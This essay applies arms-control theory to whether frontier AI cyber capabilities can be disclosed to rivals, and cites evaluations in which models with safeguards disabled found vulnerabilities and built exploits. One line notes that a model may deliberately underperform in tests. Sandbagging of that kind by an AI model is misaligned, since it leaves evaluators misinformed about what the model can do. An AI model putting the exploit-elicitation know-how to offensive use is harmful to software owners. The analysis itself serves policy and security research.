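# Which frontier AI capabilities can be disclosed to rivals without revealing offensive uses

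## Why a defensive capability is hard to show to a rival

Disclosure is any deliberate act by which a state or an AI developer gives a rival evidence about a capability, such as publishing a test score, giving a demonstration, admitting inspectors or granting access to the system itself. A rival is another state or developer that competes with the discloser and might use that evidence against it. Most of the theory comes from the study of arms control, where governments have long wanted to prove one thing about their forces without revealing everything else. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, now raises the same problem because many of its abilities are dual-use, suited to attack as well as to protection or civilian work.

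A company and an attacker can use the same model to find vulnerabilities, the security flaws in software. Both can run it on the company's code and get the same list of flaws. Their work differs only afterward, when the company repairs the flaws and the attacker writes an exploit, which is working code that uses a flaw to break in. Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic released in 2026 only to selected users, is a model of this kind. This overlap makes it hard for the developer or its government to convince a rival that the model protects software. A list of repaired flaws proves that the model can find flaws, but doesn't show how many others the owner has kept for itself. A demonstration on the rival's own software would convince the rival that the model is powerful, and would probably frighten it. Giving the rival a copy of the model would answer most of its questions, but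 would also give it a tool for attacks.

### Three reasons to disclose

What counts as good evidence depends on what the discloser wants the rival to believe.

If the aim is reassurance, the rival must come to believe that the discloser will not use the capability against it. Proof of what a system can do is only indirect evidence of how the discloser intends to use it. West Germany needed to reassure the Soviet Union in 1967, during negotiations over the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that officials in Bonn worried the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, because it could check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

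To be deterred, a rival must instead believe that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good. The discloser therefore wants to look strong. Evidence of how well the defence performs helps with this, but evidence of how it works may show the rival a way around it. Sometimes deterrence even depends on the rival's ignorance. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen so low that Britain could accept the risk only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers also feared that once France saw the state of British defences, it would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

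For a warning about a shared danger to work, the rival must believe that the danger is real, that it threatens the rival too, and that the discloser is not exaggerating to slow the rival down. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on joint action against China's nuclear programme. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Khrushchev did not take up the hints and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear arms. Khrushchev did not dispute that the programme existed but disagreed about what it meant for him, and more evidence of the programme would not have changed that.

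Evidence that helps with one aim can therefore damage another. Disclosing a high score at finding vulnerabilities may deter an attacker or warn a rival that its own software is weak, but it is a poor way to reassure anyone.

### The security dilemma

A state that tells the truth about its defensive aims can still alarm its neighbours. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The neighbours cannot be sure of the state's intentions, so they arm in response, which gives the state new reason for fear. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (online 2011) credits Robert Jervis with showing how states with compatible basic goals can still end up in competition and at war.

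Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma weakens under two conditions. Defence can have the advantage over offence, and a defensive posture can look different from an offensive one. When the postures look different, a state that only wants to be safe can protect itself without threatening anyone, and others can see that it has done so. The two conditions vary independently, so there are four possible worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the postures apart. A flaw-finding model does badly on the second condition, whatever the balance of attack and defence in software.

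There is a historical reason to be cautious about the distinction between offensive and defensive capabilities. Diplomats between the world wars tried to sort weapons this way, and each state argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports in its appendix little sign in British and American records that this sorting decided which arms the powers agreed to limit. What outsiders could observe mattered much more than the owner's label. The powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where any spy could count them.

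### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe start from that observation, but they focus on the distinction between military and civilian use instead of the one between offence and defence. They call the ease of telling military from civilian use *distinguishability*. The two distinctions differ, since an air-defence battery is plainly military but mostly defensive. An outsider has trouble making either distinction for a flaw-finding model, so the term can cover either.

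They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, whereas a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.
- **Development pathway.** The question is how far the civilian and military versions share equipment and methods on the way to completion.
- **Deployment pattern.** Identical technology may still sit in different places and behave differently in use.
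- **Speed of conversion.** A slow conversion gives others time to notice.

Low distinguishability makes cheating easier to hide, so a rival needs more information before it can believe a claim of peaceful use. How much disclosing that information harms the inspected side depends on the second dimension, *integration*, which is how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to rule out armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, how many the country could build in wartime, and a manufacturer's trade secrets. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals a lot about nuclear technology but relatively little about the army.

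Vaynman and Volpe applied the two dimensions to twenty-four weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, for twenty-nine episodes in all. The corners of their scheme look like this:

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range rockets after 1970: treaties with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
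| **High integration** | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and spacecraft after 1970: proposals, but no treaty limiting the weapons |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because a rival needs intrusive checks there and the inspected state cannot accept them. Of the five technologies they place in it, only biotechnology has an arms agreement, and that agreement has no verification protocol. They count twenty-three of the twenty-nine episodes as strongly supporting the theory. The two people who proposed the theory also coded the cases, so I would treat the number as a summary of their reading of history more than an independent test.

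Spacecraft are the closest historical parallel to the flaw-finding model. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that disclosure through inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

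A technology can also become easier to show to a rival over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and insisted on inspections, partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. The talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known above-ground pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and agreements followed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this change to the divergence between missiles and space rockets, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. (Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers.) The two explanations may both be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests that a discloser can change how it builds and deploys a system to make its purpose easier to see, while the second suggests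 that it has to wait for its rival's surveillance to improve.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman put the underlying tension into a formal model of two states. State B can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. State A offers B a better settlement in return for restraint, and detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability $\tau$, which rises as B opens itself to monitoring. B resists the temptation to cheat secretly if

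$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n - V_p].$$

The left side is what B stands to lose. $S$ is the joint gain from a deal rather than a breakdown, which is the most A could use to reward B. The bracket before it is the chance that A finds out, either because B's new weapons appear or because A catches the attempt earlier. $\delta$ discounts the future. The right side is what B stands to gain, which is its position once armed, $W_n$, compared with its position after being punished, $V_p$, less the cost of trying. The smallest $\tau$ that satisfies the inequality is the *transparency requirement*.

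Openness has a second effect, though. A's inspectors see more than the thing they came to check, and what they see would help A in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness A does better by exploiting its new knowledge than by keeping the deal. That ceiling is the *security requirement*. If A's own spies and satellites do not provide enough transparency, a deal is possible only when the floor lies below the ceiling:

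$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}.$$

In the model, if monitoring reveals whether B is complying and nothing else of military value, a deal always exists, however strong B's temptation to cheat. The obstacle is the other military information that monitoring can reveal. Better instruments do not necessarily remove this obstacle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve the monitoring of an agreement and also make espionage more effective.

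In the model's treaty, A gives B something in exchange for B's restraint. A developer that publishes evidence unasked may get nothing in return, so it has less reason to accept exposure, but it faces the same floor and ceiling.

Iraq before the 2003 war is an example of a state that could not safely prove a true claim. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove the suspension, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had hidden the programmes, which also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between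 proving its claim and protecting the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse, and there would have been no war. That is a strong claim, and it leaves little room for other motives on either side. The case does seem to me to support a narrower point, that a rival cannot easily tell whether a state is refusing inspection to protect a secret weapon or something else.

### The 1963 test ban

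The negotiations over nuclear testing show one way rivals can reach a partial agreement when the trade-off blocks a full one. In 1958 an East–West conference of scientists in Geneva estimated that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Underground tests were harder to identify because they can resemble earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

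The argument then narrowed to the number of inspections allowed each year. Burr and Montford describe an American standard of twenty, later eight to ten, with Kennedy willing to consider six or even five. Moscow's usual figure was three. It withdrew that offer in late 1961, and a year later suggested two or three again. The gap was small but hard to close, because Washington saw each visit as another chance to catch a violation, while Moscow saw it as a chance for foreigners to look around. American officials recognised in a 1963 government paper, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, that access to Soviet territory might yield targets for a nuclear strike. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring in spies. He explained more plainly in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak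 position."

His suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The American demand rested partly on a technical mistake. New data had wrongly suggested that telling tests from earthquakes was much harder than the Geneva experts had thought, which led the United States to demand more transparency.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, also stopped insisting that any ban be comprehensive. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that excluding underground tests eliminated the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. The parties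 had limited the ban to tests that each could check for from outside the others' territory.

The drawback of the 1963 treaty was that underground testing became routine and the superpowers went on developing new weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing even if a full ban could be verified, and their opposition could have defeated such a treaty in the Senate. The trade-off therefore explains the terms of the 1963 treaty better than it explains why neither government pushed harder for a broader one.

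### Why general-purpose models do badly on both dimensions

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at the developer OpenAI, is an early application of these ideas to modern AI. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology, which spreads through a whole economy as electricity did. The paper examines foundation models, large models trained on vast data that people adapt to many tasks. The dilemma is that the same models raise both civilian productivity and military power, so states will want them everywhere, and each state will then struggle to tell what another is using them for.

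Hickey follows the problem through four stages. The first is inputs. Data, algorithms and computing power all serve both civilian and military purposes, so the computers that model the climate can also simulate a war. The second is the trained model, whose capabilities also carry over. A system for medical diagnosis, for example, could help sort the wounded on a battlefield. The third is the systems that people build around a model. A customer-service chatbot can become a tool for psychological operations, and software that plans commercial deliveries can plan military ones. The fourth is deployment, where access rules, partnerships with defence ministries and the cost of conversion affect what outsiders can infer. Integration is high at every stage because the models combine with so many other technologies.

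The flaw-finding model fits this picture closely. The defender's and attacker's copies can be the same file, produced by the same training, and conversion may take no more than pointing the model at somebody else's code. Of the four attributes of distinguishability, only the pattern of deployment offers much to observe. A rival could look at whose software the model examines and whether repairs or break-ins follow. Integration makes even this hard to show, because full records of the model's use could reveal unrepaired flaws in every customer's software. Inspecting the model itself could also expose the methods behind the developer's other products.

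Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges" because any sign of military use would lie deep inside the system, and states would refuse to open the system for fear of what else it would reveal. This forecast rests on theory, as AI is not among the twenty-four technologies they studied, and they deliberately left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons. The twenty-four do include cyber weapons, which fall in the dead zone.

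Hickey is less pessimistic, I think because Vaynman and Volpe give a whole technology one grade, while Hickey lets distinguishability vary from stage to stage. Hickey treats computing power as the most promising of the inputs and deployment policy as something that companies and governments can change. Hickey offers examples and a treaty analogy for this, but does not test whether a suspicious rival would believe any of it. A discloser could still use the approach, since a model that is ambiguous in general may have particular uses whose effects a rival can see. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that where states cannot limit a capability, they manage behaviour instead and watch the effects of actions. They admit that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

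## Stating exactly what is to be shown

A government that calls its AI model defensive may mean that the model can repair software, that it cannot attack, or that nobody will order it to attack. A rival would need different evidence for each claim, and that evidence would reveal different information. The claims a discloser might want to prove fall into five kinds, shown here for a model that finds flaws in software.

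| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it | What the evidence gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability:** the system can do X | It can find and repair flaws in web browsers | One success that an outsider can confirm | That the feat is possible, and the method if the owner shows the work |
| **Level:** it does X this well | It repairs 80% of flaws of a stated kind at a stated cost | Repeated trials under known conditions | Speed, cost and reliability, which help a rival plan around the defence |
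| **Absence:** it cannot do Y | It cannot write a working exploit | Many failures in front of testers who tried hard to make it succeed | Deep access to the model, and the testers' best methods |
| **Configuration:** its settings or permissions allow only X | The copy that customers use works only on their own code | Proof of which model, safeguards and access rules are running | The design of the safeguards, and perhaps the customers' unrepaired flaws |
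| **Intention:** its owner will use it only for X | The owner will not attack anyone with it | The owner's conduct over time, and promises that are costly to break | Plans, operations and partners |

### One success proves an ability

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, produced clear evidence that a model could take over a simulated company network. AISI's test, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to chain together 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

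The seven failures do not weaken the claim that Mythos Preview can carry out this attack, because one genuine success would have been enough to show it. It also would not matter if the test had limited the model, because the model succeeded anyway.

It matters whether the test was easier than a real attack. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. Saying that Mythos Preview "can break into companies" would have gone beyond the evidence.

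The same care applies to a harder test that AISI reported in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines already inside the network. These runs show that the models can take over a fairly well-secured network from a foothold inside it when automated protection is running but no security team is there to respond.

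An outsider can often confirm that a system has an ability without learning how the system did the task. AISI could announce these results without publishing a step-by-step record of the attacks. Every competing laboratory would still learn from the announcement alone that current models can do the task. The published figures also include time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

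Evidence from real software is more dangerous to disclose. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that an older OpenAI model found and exploited serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in several real systems. The most direct way to prove such a find is to reveal the flaw, which a rival could then use until the maker repairs it.

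### Elicitation and the level of a capability

A model's test results depend partly on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists several ways to do this. Testers can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), rewrite its instructions, or give it hacking tools. Developers have no standard method, so it is hard to compare one developer's results with another's.

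Testers who want to know the most a model can do also switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. AISI did this for the Zero Energy tests.

The token budget also has a large effect. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes and produces. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The study warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The larger runs cost only about $10 each on average.

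AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI now recommends reporting capability as a curve of performance against token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on AISI's two early ranges, found no plateau.

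A claim about capability level therefore has to include its conditions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is a good example. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it had 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks were similar to those in AISI's collection. Changing any of these conditions can change the estimate a great deal. For the best recent models, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

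The choice of tasks matters just as much. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in one collection, 7 of 11 long scenarios in another, and all 22 in a third. The figures count any challenge the model solved at least once, so they do not measure how reliably it solves them.

Small samples add more uncertainty. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase could be due to chance, because two models that each succeed half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy support a firmer claim, that its true success rate there is at least about 78 percent.

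A discloser should also decide whether it is claiming "at least this good" or "no better than this". A state that wants to deter an attacker needs its rival to believe that its defences are at least as good as it says, and a few good results may be enough. If it wants to reassure a rival about a model's power to attack, the rival must believe that the model is no better than stated, which is a claim of absence because it means the model cannot do better however hard anyone tries.

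### What repeated failure can show

Suppose that Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones. If its true chance of success in a single attempt is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with those failures at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten failures this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$, so the model could still succeed about one time in four. The limit falls to about 10 percent after 30 failures, about 3 percent after 100, and about 1 percent after 300.

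A state could easily afford the test, so money is not the main obstacle. If each of 300 runs took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the test would cost about $50,000 and take about 4,600 hours, which testers could shorten by running many copies at once.

A limit of 1 percent may not reassure a rival. At that success rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On a live network, alarms might stop the attacker before then, but an attacker who searches a private copy of a program for flaws can keep trying without anyone noticing.

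A more serious problem is that the 300 runs measure the success rate of one version of the model on one task, with one set of instructions, tools and limits. If the model lacks a tool that it needs, every run will fail for the same reason. The formula's upper limit of 1 percent is correct for that arrangement, but it does not apply if somebody supplies the tool.

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Within weeks AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI reports that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A rival that had accepted in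 April that Mythos Preview could not complete the range would soon have been relying on an outdated claim, even though the product's name had not changed.

Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for testing. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI described even these results as a minimum, and Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved them.

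Vague wording can make a claim that a model lacks an ability seem broader than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. AISI also describes its Zero Energy simulation as hardened, and the same model solved it in every completed run. The two findings need not conflict, because AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers agree little on what counts as good security practice. A discloser that says its model "cannot defeat hardened systems" should therefore list the protections it means.

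A model may deliberately underperform in a test, or its owner may hold back the best methods, and the resulting failures would look the same as real inability.

### The cost of proving an absence

A rival has little reason to trust failures in the discloser's own tests, since the discloser wanted the model to fail. It would have more confidence in testers who wanted the model to succeed and had the skill to make it do so. Those testers would need the model with its safeguards off, a large budget and ideally permission to fine-tune it. An attacker would want much the same things. The absence of a capability is therefore one of the hardest claims to prove to a rival, and a particularly expensive one.

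Limited access to a model makes estimates of its abilities less certain. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 but could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how it was hosted. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability had a wider margin of error than those for other models because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

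Even a true claim that a model lacks a capability may not stay true. After the test, the owner can use the same elicitation methods as the testers, such as fine-tuning the model on examples of attacks or connecting it to new tools. Sometimes the owner only has to let the unchanged model use more tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time under the 2.5 million token limit, and AISI found that it also solved the sixth every time without the limit.

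A claim that a model cannot do something should specify the version, the tools and the date. A rival will also want to know how quickly the owner could add the missing ability, which is the speed of conversion in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. If conversion takes an afternoon of fine-tuning, proof that the model lacks the ability today will do little to reassure the rival.

### Where the word "defensive" belongs

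Tests of defensive skill cannot show that a model is useful only for defense. A model that repairs a thousand flaws can help defenders, but attackers also need to find flaws, so its success is some evidence that it could help them too. If a model is good at finding flaws, the claim that it cannot attack is probably false. Its owner can still make claims about how the model is configured or how they intend to use it.

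The Zero Energy results show the difference between a model's abilities and its configuration. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled and states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. A public copy and a test copy can have the same underlying abilities but respond very differently to a request for an attack.

The Frontier Model Forum says developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. A test with safeguards on can provide some evidence about configuration, but here too, a run of failed attempts can't prove that the model will never produce an exploit. If testers fail 300 times to get one, they have learned only how well the safeguards resist the methods they tried.

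The rival also needs to know that the model being tested is the same as the one in use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name this as one of three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models, along with keeping the process secure for both sides and making the evaluations effective. They think the model's identity could be confirmed technically, by checking that its code and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are the same in the test as in deployment or training. They are less hopeful about effectiveness. Even with the security problems solved, they expect that evaluators may be unable to assess many important properties because the science of evaluation is so young. It may be easier to prove which model is running, and under what rules, than to prove that it could never do a particular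 thing.

Such a proof would still cover only the copies the rival knows about. The owner may keep another copy with no safeguards, and the Zero Energy tests confirm that developers can produce one. Whether the owner will use it to attack depends on its aims and on what it would lose by breaking its word, and no test of the model can measure either.

A discloser can often avoid the word "defensive" by making narrower claims. It might say that the copy used by a group of hospitals accepts only the hospitals' own code, and that it has helped them repair 400 flaws. An outsider could check both the first claim, which is about configuration, and the second, which is about ability. A rival can accept both without believing that the model cannot attack. It may still worry about the copy that the developer keeps, but it will know which of its concerns the evidence addresses.

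## Sorting capabilities by how far defence separates from attack

Even a narrow, true claim can be risky to prove. A government that wants to prove that its model has helped hospitals repair 400 flaws may have to show the repairs, and a rival could study them to attack hospitals that have not installed them. Proving that it can spot disease outbreaks is much less risky. Four tests help a discloser estimate the risk before it shows anything.

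### Four tests

1. *Shared skill.* Does the defensive use rest on a skill that also attacks? Someone who can find a flaw in a program can go on to repair it or to break in. Installing a repair is of no use to an intruder.
2. *Copying.* Does seeing the capability help a rival build its own? The rival may learn that a task is possible, or how to do it. If it can collect enough of a model's answers, it can also train its own model to imitate them, a practice called distillation.
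3. *Countermeasures.* Does seeing the capability help a rival defeat it? A burglar who knows where the cameras point can walk around them.
4. *Reserve.* Does it reveal how much else the discloser is holding back? If a developer announces fifty serious flaws after a week's work, a rival can guess how many it might have after a year.

The shared-skill test adapts Vaynman and Volpe's concept of distinguishability, replacing military use with attack. The other tests separate harms of exposure that Coe and Vaynman's model combines.

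The answers to these tests depend on whether the rival sees a published score, a demonstration or a working copy. A discloser should therefore apply the tests to the least evidence that would support its claim, and apply them again if the rival asks for more.

If a rival copies a system that only repairs software, the rival's networks become harder to attack. That is a loss mainly for a state that hoped to attack them, so willingness to let rivals copy such a system is some evidence of defensive aims. A company may still refuse simply because it sells the system.

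### When states reveal secret military capabilities

Political scientists have studied the countermeasures problem most closely in weapons that depend on secrecy, which Green and Long (2017) call "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their software may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. The owner of such a method has no good way to use it for deterrence. If the owner stays silent, the enemy won't know to fear the method. The enemy will probably not believe a claim made without proof, and a demonstration would show the enemy what to fix.

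In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that a state in a long peacetime competition can gain politically by revealing such capabilities to show its strength. This qualifies the view of most earlier scholars, who emphasised that states have little reason to reveal them. Green and Long find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that can potentially be duplicated and that the adversary may not be able to counter.

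The 2017 article illustrates both conditions with Cold War cases. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command and control, including that of nuclear forces. The Americans kept the programme secret. It would have been extremely valuable in a war, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

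The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007. It released intercepted voice messages from Soviet air defence to show that Moscow was lying about the shootdown. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique. The Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption, and their air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the change.

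Submarine tracking is a better test of whether the fear of countermeasures was justified, because the United States did not choose to reveal that capability. During the 1960s the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully, and American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover even part of the capability.

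These cases illustrate the theory but offer only limited evidence for it. Green and Long say only that their two conditions "may have been" why Washington released the Flight 007 intercepts, and much of what they report about CANOPY WING is allegation.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets could better anticipate the threat, but it saw no sign of a Soviet system that could counter it. Such deception may help deterrence, but it is a poor choice for reassurance or warning, since a rival that discovers the lie will doubt the state's other evidence.

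A state can keep the details of a capability secret without lying about it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, distinguishes a capability, which is the ability to do something, from a weapon, which is a tool for doing it. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a given distance while withholding the technical data on the missile. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly in war if its crews never practise with it in realistic conditions. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes a more hostile use of partial disclosure, in which a state provokes competitors into spending money on countermeasures based on an incomplete understanding of the threat.

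A single software exploit fits Green and Long's definition almost perfectly, because the software's maker can end its usefulness with a patch. A model that produces exploits fits less well, because it can look for another flaw after the maker repairs one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, more than 99 percent of them still unpatched. A developer with that many can reveal a large number of individual flaws and still hold a reserve. But a rival that sees the developer reveal them so readily will conclude that it has plenty more, so disclosure needs a separate test for whether it exposes the reserve.

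Green and Long's two conditions also leave out the risk that a rival copies the capability. Their 2017 article calls a capability unique when it is irreplaceable, so this condition covers the owner losing the capability but not a rival acquiring it too. In *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed the risk that the technology spreads. This risk matters at least as much for AI, because a rival may learn from a disclosure how to build a similar system.

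### Finding flaws and building exploits

Flaw-finding fails the shared-skill test outright. Carlini and colleagues searched for vulnerabilities by putting a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and asking Mythos Preview to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, and ran the program to check. For large projects, the team first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then assigned copies of the model to different files.

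Publishing the procedure for finding flaws gives away fairly little, since the ability lies mostly in the model. A rival with an equally good model could use the procedure immediately, but any other rival would gain only a modest improvement. Countermeasures also pose little risk, because a rival that repairs its own software hurts the discloser only if the discloser wanted to exploit those flaws. The bigger problem is that published costs and results help a rival estimate how many flaws the discloser holds in reserve. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and a rival can scale those figures to any budget.

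Building an exploit seems a more natural place to draw the line between defence and attack, and until recently models were bad at it. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards a full exploit.

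The figure of 181 shows that the model had become much better at building exploits, but not that it had found 181 ways into a user's computer. It counts successful attempts, so several may have used the same flaw. Mozilla had already patched all of these flaws in the next version of Firefox. The test also used a stand-in for part of the browser and left out the sandbox that normally confines an attack, along with the browser's other layers of protection.

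Two harder benchmarks from academic researchers support the finding of a large jump. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report Anthropic's results on both:

- ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It awards its top grade only to a model that can run code of its choice throughout the V8 process, which requires escaping a sandbox. Mythos Preview earned the top grade on 21 flaws. No other model did so even once with the standard tools, though one managed it twice with a proprietary set. Every model tested could at least trigger the flaws.
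- ExploitGym draws on 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and other open-source software. With two hours per task and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15.

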